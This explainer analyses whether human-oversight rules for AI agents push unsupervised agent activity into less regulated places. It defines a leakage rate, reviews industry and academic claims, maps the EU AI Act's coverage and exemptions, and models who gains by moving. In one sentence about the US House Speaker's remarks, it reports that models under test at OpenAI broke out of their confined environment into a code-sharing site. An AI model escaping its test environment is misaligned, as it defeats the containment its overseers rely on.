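# Do oversight rules push autonomous AI agents into less regulated settings?

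## What displacement means and how to put a number on it

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as paying, sending or deleting, over many steps. For example, an agent can book and pay for a flight, whereas a chatbot answers questions about flights. According to Just Security, popular agents make appointments and purchases, write code and do research. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* also lists managing files and completing tasks across several applications. Anthropic, which sells such agents, says that people supervise them less closely than chatbots, so agents have more chances to misunderstand what a user wanted and act on that mistake.

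Governments have responded with oversight rules, which are legal duties to have people approve, monitor or be able to stop what an agent does. The technical means already exist in some form. AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* lists human approval for certain actions, automatic monitoring, and a way to shut down an agent that malfunctions. Laws differ widely in scope, but according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), they consistently require that people be able to intervene in an autonomous system, override it or switch it off.

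Critics say that these rules push unsupervised agents into places the rules do not cover. Displacement is activity that a rule causes to appear where the rule does not apply, as distinct from activity that stops or complies.

### Why approval costs anything

Approval takes up a person's time and makes the agent wait. If a firm's purchasing agent makes 200 payments a day and a clerk needs 30 seconds to check each one, the clerk spends 100 minutes a day on that one agent. The waiting can be worse, because an agent that could have worked through the night stops at its first payment until somebody comes in.

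Most oversight rules still leave an agent room to act independently, although *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) quotes a worry among some lawyers and engineers that human oversight "may be fundamentally incompatible" with systems built to do so. A duty to be able to stop an agent restricts it far less than a duty to approve each step, and an agent that needs a signature for payments can still find the supplier and fill in the order by itself.

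People who are free to drop step-by-step approval often do. In February 2026 Anthropic studied how people use Claude Code, its programming agent, which can ask permission before each action or run with automatic approval. New users used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%, as CFA UK reports. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for beginners, according to Resilient Cyber. Anthropic concluded, in Darwin AI's paraphrase, that a duty to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, and bad code edits are often reversible in a way that payments are not. But the figures do show that approval is a burden, which gives people a reason to look for a way round it.

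### The example rule and the five places to go

The example rule is an imaginary law in one country that requires a person to approve every payment, contract or deletion before an agent carries it out. It is a uniform rule because it puts the same duty on everyone it covers, whatever their size and whatever they use the agent for.

An unsupervised agent that leaves the reach of such a rule has five places to go:

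- other countries, for instance when a firm hands its purchasing to a subsidiary abroad;
- unregulated sectors, where no authority applies the rule or checks on it;
- internal company use, if lawmakers wrote the rule for products that firms offer to customers and a firm runs the agent only on its own books;
- small firms, if the law exempts them or inspectors never get to them;
- self-hosted open-weight systems, in which a user downloads a model's trained parameters and runs both model and agent on a machine of their own, with no supplier for a regulator to call.

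The example rule as worded has no exemption for small firms or internal use. Real laws often include such exemptions, and a rule written to cover everyone may not do so in practice.

### Four responses, one of which is displacement

A travel company whose AI agent books and pays for hotels can respond to an oversight rule in four ways. It can comply by having a clerk approve each payment. It can stop using the agent and have its staff make the bookings again. If it sells the agent to other businesses, it can withdraw the product from the country with the rule and keep offering it unchanged elsewhere. Or it can move the unsupervised payments somewhere the rule does not apply.

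Only moving to a less regulated setting counts as displacement. The other responses may be expensive, and losing a useful product is a real loss to a country, but they don't cause unsupervised payments elsewhere.

People who argue about AI rules often confuse withdrawing from a market with moving work elsewhere. OpenAI warned of both in its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025), submitted as evidence to the British government on copyright and the training of AI models. It said developers would "deprioritize the market" if Britain made them disclose more than other countries do, which is withdrawal. It also said expensive compliance would give developers "incentives to train models elsewhere", which is a move. Adding the two together would count a product as displaced when British customers are simply doing without it.

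A measure of displacement should count unsupervised actions rather than firms. After a supplier withdraws, its customers may turn to a foreign service or download an open-weight model, so their activity moves even though the supplier's does not. A company can also move its headquarters abroad without displacing anything, because the rule still covers every payment it makes for customers at home.

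### The leakage rate

The leakage rate is the rise in uncovered activity caused by a rule, divided by the fall in covered activity caused by the same rule. "Activity" means unsupervised agent actions, measured in whatever unit suits the rule. For the example rule, that could be the number of payments per month or the total amount paid. The unit is worth choosing before looking at any results, because one contract can matter more than a thousand small purchases.

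Say that covered unsupervised activity falls from 100 units to 70, and uncovered activity rises by 10.

Leakage rate = 10 ÷ 30 = 1/3

Total unsupervised activity has fallen by 20. A third of what left the covered area reappeared outside it, and the rest complied, stopped or ended when a supplier withdrew. A third is realistic, close to what economists found for bank lending in the UK. The total falls as long as leakage, the share that reappears outside the covered area, stays below 1.

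A lower total does not have to mean less harm. A payment by a self-hosted agent that keeps no logs may be worse than the same payment by a bank's agent. Let *d* be the harm of a displaced unit relative to a unit before the rule, and assume for now that the other 20 units become harmless. The rule then removes 30 units of harm and adds back 10 × *d*. Harm falls if 10 × *d* is less than 30, or in general if

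leakage rate × *d* < 1

With leakage of one third, a displaced unit has to be three times as harmful as before to cancel the gain.

The assumption about the other 20 units is generous. A clerk who clicks "approve" 200 times a day will miss things, and some of the harm stays. If each of those units keeps a share *s* of its old harm, the condition becomes

leakage rate × *d* + (1 − leakage rate) × *s* < 1

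If approval prevents only half the harm, the break-even in the example drops from three to two. If it prevents none, the break-even drops to one, and any increase in the harm of displaced activity leaves the country worse off than with no rule.

| Leakage rate | Break-even harm of a displaced unit, if the rest becomes harmless | Break-even if the rest keeps half its harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 times | 5.5 times |
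| 25% | 4 times | 2.5 times |
| One third | 3 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 100% | 1 times | 1 times |

Deciding whose harm to count is a political choice that arithmetic cannot settle. A finance ministry that cares only about losses at home might set *d* near zero for payments that move abroad and harm people there instead, while a regulator who counts everyone's losses would not. They could therefore agree on the exact leakage rate and still disagree about the rule.

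Leakage can also be negative. If the big software suppliers build an approval step for the covered country but leave it on for everyone, unsupervised activity declines in other countries too. Suppose it falls by 30 in the covered country and by 5 elsewhere. Leakage is then −5/30, or minus one sixth, and the total falls by 35.

Leakage is a ratio, so it doesn't show how large the effect is. A rule that cuts covered activity by 2 units and raises uncovered activity by 1 has leakage of 50%, even though both changes are tiny. Leakage also includes only the growth in uncovered activity that the rule caused, and agent use is growing nearly everywhere. If uncovered activity in the earlier example would have grown by 8 units without any rule, only 2 of the 10 count, and leakage is one fifteenth. Chinese open-weight models show how large growth from other causes can be. According to Lawfare, their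 share of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, went from under 2% in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. Lawfare points to their low price and to American efforts to deny China technology. If an oversight rule had passed in early 2025, someone who looked only at that increase would have wrongly attributed all of it to the rule.

### Who says AI rules drive activity away

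The claim has come mostly from AI companies, and it has changed over time. In August 2024, California's legislature was about to vote on SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models. OpenAI wrote that the bill would lead the state's "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave", which Fortune (2024) reported as a prediction that companies would leave. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the bill, replied that it covered every company doing business in California, wherever its headquarters, which made the threat largely moot (Longterm Wiki). He added that the industry had predicted the same exodus over the state's privacy law, and it never happened. His first reply is stronger, because a firm gains nothing by moving its office if the duty follows the customer. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so the prediction was never tested.

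In a submission to the White House the following March, OpenAI's Lehane (2025) wrote that China benefits from "regulatory arbitrage" created by American states, since their laws are "easier to enforce with domestic AI companies". The term usually means rearranging an activity, its location or its legal form so that a lighter rule applies. Nobody does that in Lehane's account, where Chinese developers gain ground because they ignore state laws that American developers obey. This becomes displacement only if users switch to Chinese products because of the laws. The US House Speaker was still making a version of Lehane's argument in September 2026, according to Digital Journal's *US House Speaker warns curbing AI too sharply could leave China ahead* (2026), in the weeks after OpenAI revealed that models under test had broken out of their confined environment and into a code-sharing site.

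OpenAI had changed its position by then. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety requirements, but also asked Congress to avoid "driving innovation overseas" and to exempt startups and small developers.

Some people who make the claim have nothing to sell, including Tshilidzi Marwala, who wrote United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (March 2026). The article compares AI developers to merchants who dodged a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast. Marwala argues that developers who find safety audits too burdensome might move to a laxer jurisdiction instead of stopping, and that avoiding the rules then becomes a competitive edge. Large firms can pay lawyers to work through dozens of regimes, but small firms cannot. Marwala wants countries to coordinate more by recognising each other's safety standards,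 and wants developers to need auditable records to enter a market. The mechanism is plausible, but the article relies on an analogy where a count of developers who moved would be more useful.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, disputes this whole line of thought, dividing it into three complaints: that compliance costs money, that review causes delay, and that talent and capital leave. On money, IBM reported that common standards for tracking the origin of data cut its clearance time for outside data by 58%. On delay, Abiri points out that China, the supposedly unregulated rival, has had binding rules on generative AI since July 2023, and that its regulators held back Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot for about six months. On the loss of talent and capital, Abiri cites a 15% rise in funding for firms in the British financial regulator's sandbox, a scheme in which firms try out products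 under supervision. Abiri also adopts legal scholar Anu Bradford's argument that Europe lags in technology mainly because of shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, and its immigration and labour laws.

Much of this is only loosely related to the question. IBM's standards were a business tool, and a sandbox is closer to help than to a duty to approve every payment. Abiri concedes that badly designed rules do hold an industry back, and that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law passed after the 2008 crisis, raised the industry's costs by over $50 billion a year and fell hardest on small banks. The example rule burdens everyone on every action, so it looks much more like Dodd-Frank than like a sandbox.

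The numbers behind the flight argument are no better. One survey, which Abiri cites as typical of that argument, found that 43% of British founders were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad. But founders can consider a move without making one, and the complaints that came with the survey were about talent and capital for growing companies. There are also signs of a pull in the opposite direction. According to Toma (2026), in *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, Austria hopes to attract leading AI labs to the EU by promising stable law, now that American politics has disrupted companies such as Anthropic. Toma doubts, however, that law can make up for the American advantage in computing power.

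Companies and governments both use these arguments to bargain. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, 2025) treats AI rules as a contest in which each side uses the regulatory levers it has to protect its interests. On that view, a threat to leave is partly a bargaining tactic, though it may still be sincere. But nearly all of the dispute concerns where companies develop models, while the example rule concerns where agents pay, sign and delete. A model trained in Texas can pay an invoice in Lyon, so even solid proof that the labs had not moved would be weak evidence about whether the unsupervised payments had moved.

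## Finding which agents a rule leaves out

The regulatory perimeter is the line between the firms and activities a rule covers and those it does not. A law's title is a poor guide to where that line falls, so it is better to check four things in the text, in order: whom the law binds (the developer, the provider or the user), where it applies, which uses it covers, and which exemptions it grants. A duty applies to an agent only if the agent meets the first three conditions and no exemption covers it.

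The oversight duties in the EU's AI Act, the 2024 regulation that sets Europe's general rules for AI, do not cover most agents that make payments, sign documents and delete data. As of December 2026, those duties do not yet bind anyone.

### Whom the Act binds, and where

Most of the Act's duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops or commissions an AI system and supplies it or puts it to use under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than private purposes. A company that builds a purchasing agent for its own accounts department is both. It is less clear how the Act treats a model that a lab never releases.

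Article 2, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, applies the Act to providers that sell into the EU from anywhere, to deployers based in the EU, and to providers and deployers elsewhere "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". That last clause gives the Act extraterritorial scope, meaning reach over firms abroad. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, describes the case lawmakers had in mind, in which a European firm hires a contractor in another country to run a high-risk system there and send back the results. If an employer in Lyon pays a contractor in Tunis to rank its job applicants with an agent, the Act applies to the contractor wherever the server is.

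It is unclear how far that clause reaches. The Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's network regulator, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the Act applies if a system's use affects people in the EU. Article 2 is narrower, because it depends on the output being used there, and the recital is narrower still, because it refers to output intended for use in the EU. If a Texan company's agent cancels an order with a supplier in Lyon, people in Lyon are affected, but it is hard to say that anyone there is using the agent's output.

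### Which uses count

An agent inside the territory may still have almost no duties attached to it, because the Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. An AI component that keeps a lift or a medical device safe can be high-risk if the product needs an outside safety assessment. Software agents are more likely to qualify through artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections.

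The list of high-risk uses does not include paying suppliers, signing contracts or deleting files. A travel company's agent that books and pays for hotels is therefore outside the high-risk class however much it spends. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* estimates that 85% of AI systems face no requirements. That estimate dates from the preparation of the original proposal, before agents were common, and it counts systems rather than their actions, so it does not measure the share of agent actions that face no requirements.

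Article 6(3) exempts systems in a listed area that pose no significant risk, for instance because they do a narrow procedural task such as spotting duplicate applications. The Slovenian regulator AKOS notes in *High-risk AI systems* that the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before launch, and authorities can ask to see the document.

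Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a high-risk system remains high-risk when a person is added to the process, because the person does not change what the system is for, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. Dividing the work among several small agents doesn't avoid the classification either. The draft treats them as one system if their combined output influences a listed decision, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's guide.

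### What the Act requires of a high-risk agent

The example rule requires a signature before each payment, but the Act requires much less. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, providers must design a high-risk system so that people can monitor it, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Article 14 requires confirmation before action only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must each verify a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for police and border work.

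The European Commission's *Article 26* text sets out the deployer's duties. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. Employers must inform workers before using such a system on them.

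So a high-risk agent may often act first while a person watches and can step in, which gives its owner less reason to move it to a less regulated setting. Future evidence about the AI Act will therefore be of little use for predicting how firms would respond to a rule as burdensome as the example rule.

### Exemptions, and where each one stops

The exemptions are mostly in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, and they are narrower than their names suggest. The research exemption covers work on a system before anyone puts it on the market or into service, but not tests in real-world conditions. It also covers systems built solely for scientific research. The military exemption applies only when the purpose is exclusively military, defence or national security. If a defence ministry lends its purchasing agent to the health ministry, the exemption no longer covers that use.

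Personal use exempts only the user. For example, someone whose agent books a family holiday has no duties as a deployer, but the company that sold the agent keeps any duties it had.

The open-source exemption causes the most confusion because there are two, one for systems and one for models. According to Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act*, a system released under a free and open-source licence is outside the Act unless someone places it on the market or puts it into service as a high-risk system, or it falls under the Act's prohibitions or transparency duties. An open-source agent that reconciles invoices is therefore exempt, but the same code loses the exemption if it is offered as a tool for screening CVs. Developers of open models are excused from some documentation duties. According to the European Commission's *Recital 104*, that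 relief ends once a model presents systemic risk, the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models. Under another recital, the open-source exceptions do not cover components that a developer charges for, including through paid support.

More than one exemption can apply to the same agent. When a private person downloads an open-source agent and lets it spend their own money, personal use exempts the user, and the open-source licence may exempt the agent's developer. That may leave only the developer of the underlying model with duties.

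The Act's high-risk duties apply to small firms too, whereas some American state laws bind only developers above a revenue threshold. Small firms do get lighter paperwork, including a simplified form for technical documentation. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) sort the ways firms might legally avoid the Act's requirements by whether a firm stays out of scope, qualifies for an exemption or falls into a category with lighter requirements.

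### One agent, three legal positions

The owner of a ten-person design studio uses an assistant agent on a personal account to sort private email and pay the gym. The owner has no duties under the Act.

Then the owner lets it handle the studio's supplier invoices. That is professional use, so the studio becomes a deployer. Paying invoices is not a listed use, so the studio takes on almost no new duties beyond a general one to support its staff's AI literacy.

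A month later the studio advertises a job, and the owner asks the agent to read 80 applications and pick ten people to interview. Annex III lists the analysis and filtering of job applications, including the screening of CVs, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out. The exception for minor tasks doesn't apply, because choosing people on their experience and skills is profiling. In its *Employment* guidance, the European Commission gives a job-matching and ranking tool as an example of a high-risk system and rules out the exception because the tool's recommendations directly affect which candidates reach employers.

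Under Article 25, the studio has more than a deployer's duties, because anyone who turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk use becomes its provider and takes on all the design, documentation and assessment duties. The original supplier must normally help by handing over technical documentation and giving access for tests. But under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, a supplier does not have to help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to become a high-risk one. A ten-person studio could therefore have to complete all of a provider's documentation with no right to the supplier's help. If the supplier had advertised the agent for hiring, the supplier would be the provider instead, and according to Secure Privacy, a disclaimer in the terms of service would not change that.

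The software never changed, so a register of products would be a poor way to count the agents a rule covers. A firm can move into or out of the rule's scope by giving the same agent a different task.

### When the duties start

The July amendment also postponed the high-risk duties, which were to start applying in August 2026, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Commission's FAQ page now gives these dates:

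- 2 February 2025 for the prohibitions and AI literacy;
- 2 August 2025 for general-purpose models;
- 2 August 2026 for transparency duties and the start of enforcement;
- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring;
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products.

Articles 14 and 26 take effect on the last two dates. A firm that took an agent out of the EU in 2026 was either anticipating a duty that had not yet begun or acting for some other reason.

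Older systems get more time. A high-risk system already on the market when its date arrives stays outside the duties until its design changes significantly. The grace period attaches to the type and model, so a supplier can go on selling new copies of an unchanged system. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. (The FAQ page still gives August 2026 as the cut-off for older systems. The amended Article 111 ties it to the new dates, and the regulation is what counts.)

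How much this matters for agents depends on what counts as a significant change. Suppliers often replace the model inside an agent within months. If a new model counts, the grace period will end quickly for most agents. If it doesn't, hiring agents launched before December 2027 could stay outside the rule for years, and someone measuring displacement might mistake them for agents that had moved to less regulated settings.

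### Rules that draw the line by technology, or bind nobody

American bank regulators excluded AI agents by type of technology rather than by use. In April 2026 the three federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a faulty or misused quantitative model. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin from the office that supervises national banks, excludes generative and agentic AI from the new guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The cover letter to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) does not mention the exclusion, but Bowman (2026), the Fed's vice chair for supervision, confirmed it in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*.

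A line like that can give different status to two systems that do the same job at the same bank. The guidance covers a statistical model that scores loan applicants but not an agent built on a language model that reads the same applications. In a binding rule, this would give banks an incentive to switch to the less supervised tool. Here the incentive is small, because the guidance sets no enforceable standards and the OCC promises no supervisory criticism for ignoring it. The guidance is also aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets.

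The excluded agents are still subject to supervision. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reads the guidance as leaving them under the general risk-management expectations for banks, and Bowman expects other governance practices to cover them. The agencies also plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of agentic AI. They had not yet done so as of July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

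The Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, is much closer to the example rule, but it is voluntary. It advises firms to limit what an agent can access and to set checkpoints where a person must approve, and it suggests these for actions that are hard to undo, such as payments and permanent deletions. A firm that dislikes this advice can ignore it without moving anything, so the framework should displace almost nothing, but it may also do very little to change how firms use agents.

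### Reading too much into a gap

An exemption usually frees one party from one set of duties, as with personal use or the banks' agents, and a use that the AI rule doesn't cover may still fall under other laws. People who look for gaps tend to miss one of these points.

The second mistake is more serious for anyone estimating displacement. The AI Act leaves consumer protection and product safety law in place and lets member states keep laws that protect workers better, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Data protection law also applies. A company that lets an agent sign contracts can be bound by them. In 2024, although Canada had no AI statute, a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a discount.

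These laws mostly apply after harm has occurred, and none of them requires a person to approve a payment. An unsupervised payment that moves outside an oversight rule therefore still counts as uncovered in the leakage rate, even if contract law applies to it. But a firm that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to limit them. The effect of these other laws therefore belongs in *d*, the relative harm of a displaced unit, and an analyst who assumes that no other law applies will set *d* too high.

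### The example rule's coverage

The example rule makes clear whom it binds and which actions it covers, but not where it applies. "In one country" could refer to the location of the user, the machine or the person who gets the money. In the table, it refers to where the user is established, and the country is assumed to be in the EU so that the two laws, which barely overlap, can be compared.

| Unsupervised agent | Example rule | AI Act oversight duties, once they apply | Other law that still applies |
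|---|---|---|---|
| Travel company's agent pays for hotels | Covered | None: not a listed use | Contract and consumer law |
| Firm's agent pays its own suppliers | Covered, though outsiders rarely see the payments | None: not a listed use | Contract, tax and accounting law |
| Three-person shop's agent orders stock | Covered, though an inspection is unlikely | None: not a listed use | Contract and tax law |
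| Private person's self-hosted agent shops online | Covered on paper, with no supplier to check | None: personal use | Contract and payments law |
| Subsidiary abroad pays suppliers abroad | Outside | None: not a listed use | The other country's law |
| Foreign retailer's agent refunds customers at home | Outside, unless the rule follows the customer | None: not a listed use | Consumer law at home |
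| Agent emails clients or overwrites files | Outside: neither action is on the rule's list | None: not a listed use | Liability and data protection law |
| Employer's agent rejects job applicants | Outside, unless it also deletes their files | Covered | Discrimination, employment and data protection law |
| Bank's agent scores a person's loan application | Outside until it signs the loan | Covered | Banking and consumer credit law |
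| Army's agent buys spare parts | Covered: the rule has no military exemption | None: military use | Procurement law |

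## Working out who would gain by moving

Escaping an oversight rule pays only if escape costs less than the supervision it avoids. An actor moves when

supervision cost saved > cost of moving + profit lost with the market + expected penalties + loss of quality

with every term in euros a year. The same comparison works for a supplier that simply withdraws from a country. The profit lost is then everything it earned there.

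### Estimating each term

The supervision cost is the number of approvals times the minutes each one takes times the wage. At 10,000 approvals a month, 1.5 minutes each and €40 an hour, supervision takes 250 hours a month and costs €120,000 a year. The volume and the time are illustrative, but the wage is realistic. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) uses €40 an hour for staff in information services. An earlier study for the Commission, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), used €32, and most of the experts who discussed that rate at a workshop thought it was too low.

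A firm that counts only the wages of its human overseers misses the cost of delay. Some respondents to the Commission's consultation objected that human oversight does the most damage where a system has to react fast, as in high-frequency trading, according to Renda and colleagues. A firm can estimate this cost by counting the bookings that sell out or the discounts that expire while its agent waits for approval.

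Other corrections make the saving smaller. If the accounts department already signs off every payment above €5,000, the firm would still pay for those approvals after moving, so they don't count towards the saving. The saving also can't exceed what the agent is worth to the firm. If an agent saves a firm €70,000 a year in staff time, the firm would drop it rather than spend €120,000 a year supervising it, so the most it could gain by moving is €70,000 a year.

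The cost of moving includes lawyers, a new subsidiary, and the transfer of software and contracts. The firm pays most of this once, so it has to spread the cost over the years in which it expects to benefit. A move that costs €90,000 comes to €30,000 a year over three years. If the firm expects the new country to pass the same rule within a year, it has to count the full €90,000 against a single year's savings.

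How much profit a firm loses by moving depends mainly on whether the rule applies to firms based in a jurisdiction or to firms serving customers there. In the first case, the firm can move and keep its customers, so it loses almost no profit. In the second, it can escape the rule only by giving up those customers. The loss should be measured in profit rather than revenue because a firm that leaves a market also stops paying the costs of serving it.

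The expected penalty for a firm that stays within a rule's reach and ignores it is the fine times the chance of having to pay it. For a firm that has lawfully left, it is zero. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026), published by the Washington think tank ITIF, points out that the AI Act sets its maximum fines as a share of worldwide turnover, whatever the AI product earns. On Nagrath's figures, Microsoft had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, and a projected $13 billion a year from AI. The highest maximum, 7% for prohibited practices, would be almost $20 billion for Microsoft, more than its whole AI business brings in. The maximum for breaching the oversight duties is 3%, or about $8.5 billion. If the chance of paying that full amount were one in a thousand, the expected penalty would be about $8.5 million. Nagrath's argument is about the maximum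 fine, but a forecast of whether firms would move also needs the probability of paying it, and nobody has a good estimate of that for duties that do not yet apply.

Loss of quality is what the actor gives up by using a worse agent or location. For a purchasing agent, it could be the number of extra wrong orders per month times the cost of correcting one.

### A bank, a software seller and a lone developer

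Suppose a bank's agent makes 10,000 payments a month for customers in the country, and the rule applies according to where the customer is. The bank could run the agent from an office abroad, but every payment would still need approval, so it would pay for the move and save nothing. To save the €120,000, it would have to close those customers' accounts, which a bank with enough customers to generate 10,000 payments a month is unlikely to do.

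The software seller runs a purchasing agent for 100 businesses in the country and employs the people who approve its payments. Before paying their wages, it earns a profit of €80,000 a year there. Compliance would turn this into a loss of €40,000, so the seller withdraws. A seller that earns €500,000 keeps €380,000 after paying for supervision, so it complies. Moving the head office would help neither of them, because their customers would still be in the country. The smaller seller could break even by raising its price by €400 a year per customer, but only if it lost none of them.

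The lone developer uses an online agent whose supplier has added an approval step that users cannot turn off. The developer spends 7.5 hours a month on 300 approvals, which costs €3,600 a year at the same wage. A self-hosted agent has no such step unless its user adds one. Setting it up takes three days, worth €960. Renting a machine costs €600 a year, and the weaker model's mistakes cost another €500 a year. The example rule still formally applies, so the developer also risks a fine, say a 1% chance each year of €10,000, which adds an expected €100 a year. The total is €2,160 in the first year and €1,200 in each later one. The developer switches and is €1,440 better off by the end of the first year.

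That sum is too small to persuade a company to build a subsidiary abroad. But if a thousand such developers moved, they would remove 300,000 actions a month from supervision, the same number as 30 sellers of the size above.

### Which assumption matters most

The bank would save nothing by moving, whatever its wages or volumes, because the rule follows its customers. If the rule followed the bank's office instead, the bank could save the full €120,000 for a moving cost of perhaps €30,000 a year, and keep every account.

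For the seller, the size of the supervision bill matters, and the table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Supervision cost per year | Seller earning €80,000 | Seller earning €500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €120,000 | Withdraws | Complies |
| €60 an hour | €180,000 | Withdraws | Complies |
| €25 an hour | €75,000 | Complies, barely | Complies |
| 30 seconds per approval | €40,000 | Complies | Complies |
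| 5 minutes per approval | €400,000 | Withdraws | Complies |
| 2,000 approvals a month | €24,000 | Complies | Complies |
| 50,000 approvals a month | €600,000 | Withdraws | Withdraws |

The cost is the product of three inputs, so doubling any one of them doubles it. But wages might vary by only a factor of two or three, while the number of approvals can vary by a factor of a hundred, depending on how busy the agent is and whether the law exempts small payments. I therefore expect a forecaster to learn more from an agent's transaction log than from a salary survey.

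The €25 row is useful in practice because the example rule requires a person to approve each payment but does not require that person to be in the country, so a seller can hire cheaper reviewers abroad. The review work then moves abroad, but the agent is still supervised and none of its activity shifts to a less regulated setting.

The main weakness in the developer's case for switching is the chance of being caught, but it would have to rise from 1% to above 15% to eliminate the first-year gain. A setup time of seven and a half days instead of three would also eliminate it. Making self-hosted agents easier to install therefore makes switching worthwhile for people with fewer approvals to avoid.

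### Whether suppliers would apply the rule everywhere

A supplier can also obey a strict jurisdiction's rule in countries that never passed it, because one standard is cheaper than several. This is called the Brussels effect. In *The Brussels Effect*, Bradford (2012) set out five conditions for it: a large market, the capacity to enforce, strict rules, a target that cannot easily move, and a product that is expensive to split into different versions.

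The size of the EU market gives suppliers a reason to stay. Few companies can afford to give up trade with Europe, as Bradford argues in Global Finance's *How the European Union Rules the World*, and Nagrath puts American products' share of European chatbot traffic at over 95%. The suppliers of those products would lose a lot of profit by leaving. If a small country had the same rule, more of its suppliers would be like the seller who earns €80,000 there and has less to lose by leaving.

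Enforcement is harder. In 2025 the Commission estimated that its AI Office would need 50 more staff to enforce the rules on at least 230 AI systems built on general-purpose models and up to 100 more systems inside large platforms. Fifty people can question a few hundred suppliers about how their products work, but they cannot check whether a clerk really looked at an invoice, and they will rarely hear of a developer with a self-hosted agent.

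The example rule is clearly strict, since it demands more than almost any supplier does by choice. Where suppliers already build a stop button, the AI Act adds little that could spread to other countries.

Agents fall into two groups, depending on whether their work can move. Consumers stay where they are, so an agent that refunds shoppers in a country is subject to that country's law if the rule applies based on where the customer is. Capital can move, and so can much of a company's own back-office work. For example, a company that pays its suppliers through an agent can hand the job to a subsidiary abroad without customers noticing.

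The example rule fails only the condition about splitting the product. Approval is often just a setting, as it is in Claude Code, so a supplier that knows its customers' billing addresses can switch it on for one country and leave it off elsewhere. If a seller has 10,000 approvals a month in the covered country and would have 90,000 elsewhere, extending approval to everyone would cost it a further €1.08 million a year, while maintaining two settings might cost €20,000.

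In the classic cases of the Brussels effect, such as a manufacturer reformulating a chemical, the company pays for the new design once and may save money by selling it everywhere. Per-action approval is different because every extra approval takes another minute and a half of somebody's time. Logs, technical documentation and a stop button are more like the chemical, since a supplier builds them once. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts that companies will adopt parts of the EU's AI rules abroad and that other governments will copy parts of them. Duties that a supplier can meet by building something once are the most likely to spread this way. Suppliers could therefore plausibly leave a stop button on for everyone, which would be negative leakage, but they are unlikely to require a signature on each payment everywhere. The main exception is when a multinational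 customer asks for the same approval procedure in all its offices.

### What the AI Act is expected to cost

Published estimates of the AI Act's cost range from €100 million to more than €6 billion a year, and nearly all of the dispute goes back to one study. Renda and colleagues priced five duties for an average AI system worth €170,000: training data, record-keeping, information for users, human oversight, and robustness. The total was €29,277 a year, or 17% of the system's value, which fell to 11% after a discount for what firms already do.

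Human oversight accounted for €7,764 of this. The researchers assumed a tenth of a data scientist's time (€6,400), €500 of software and 27 hours of other staff time. They said they did not know how many existing systems lacked adequate oversight, what kind of oversight regulators would accept, or whether suppliers would have to redesign their systems. The €120,000 for the example rule is about 15 times as much because it pays for a decision on every action instead of part of a specialist's week.

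Renda and colleagues estimated compliance costs across the EU at €347 million to €726 million in 2025, assuming that 10% of systems would be high-risk. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) put them at €100 million to €500 million, or up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI, with another 2–5% for verification.

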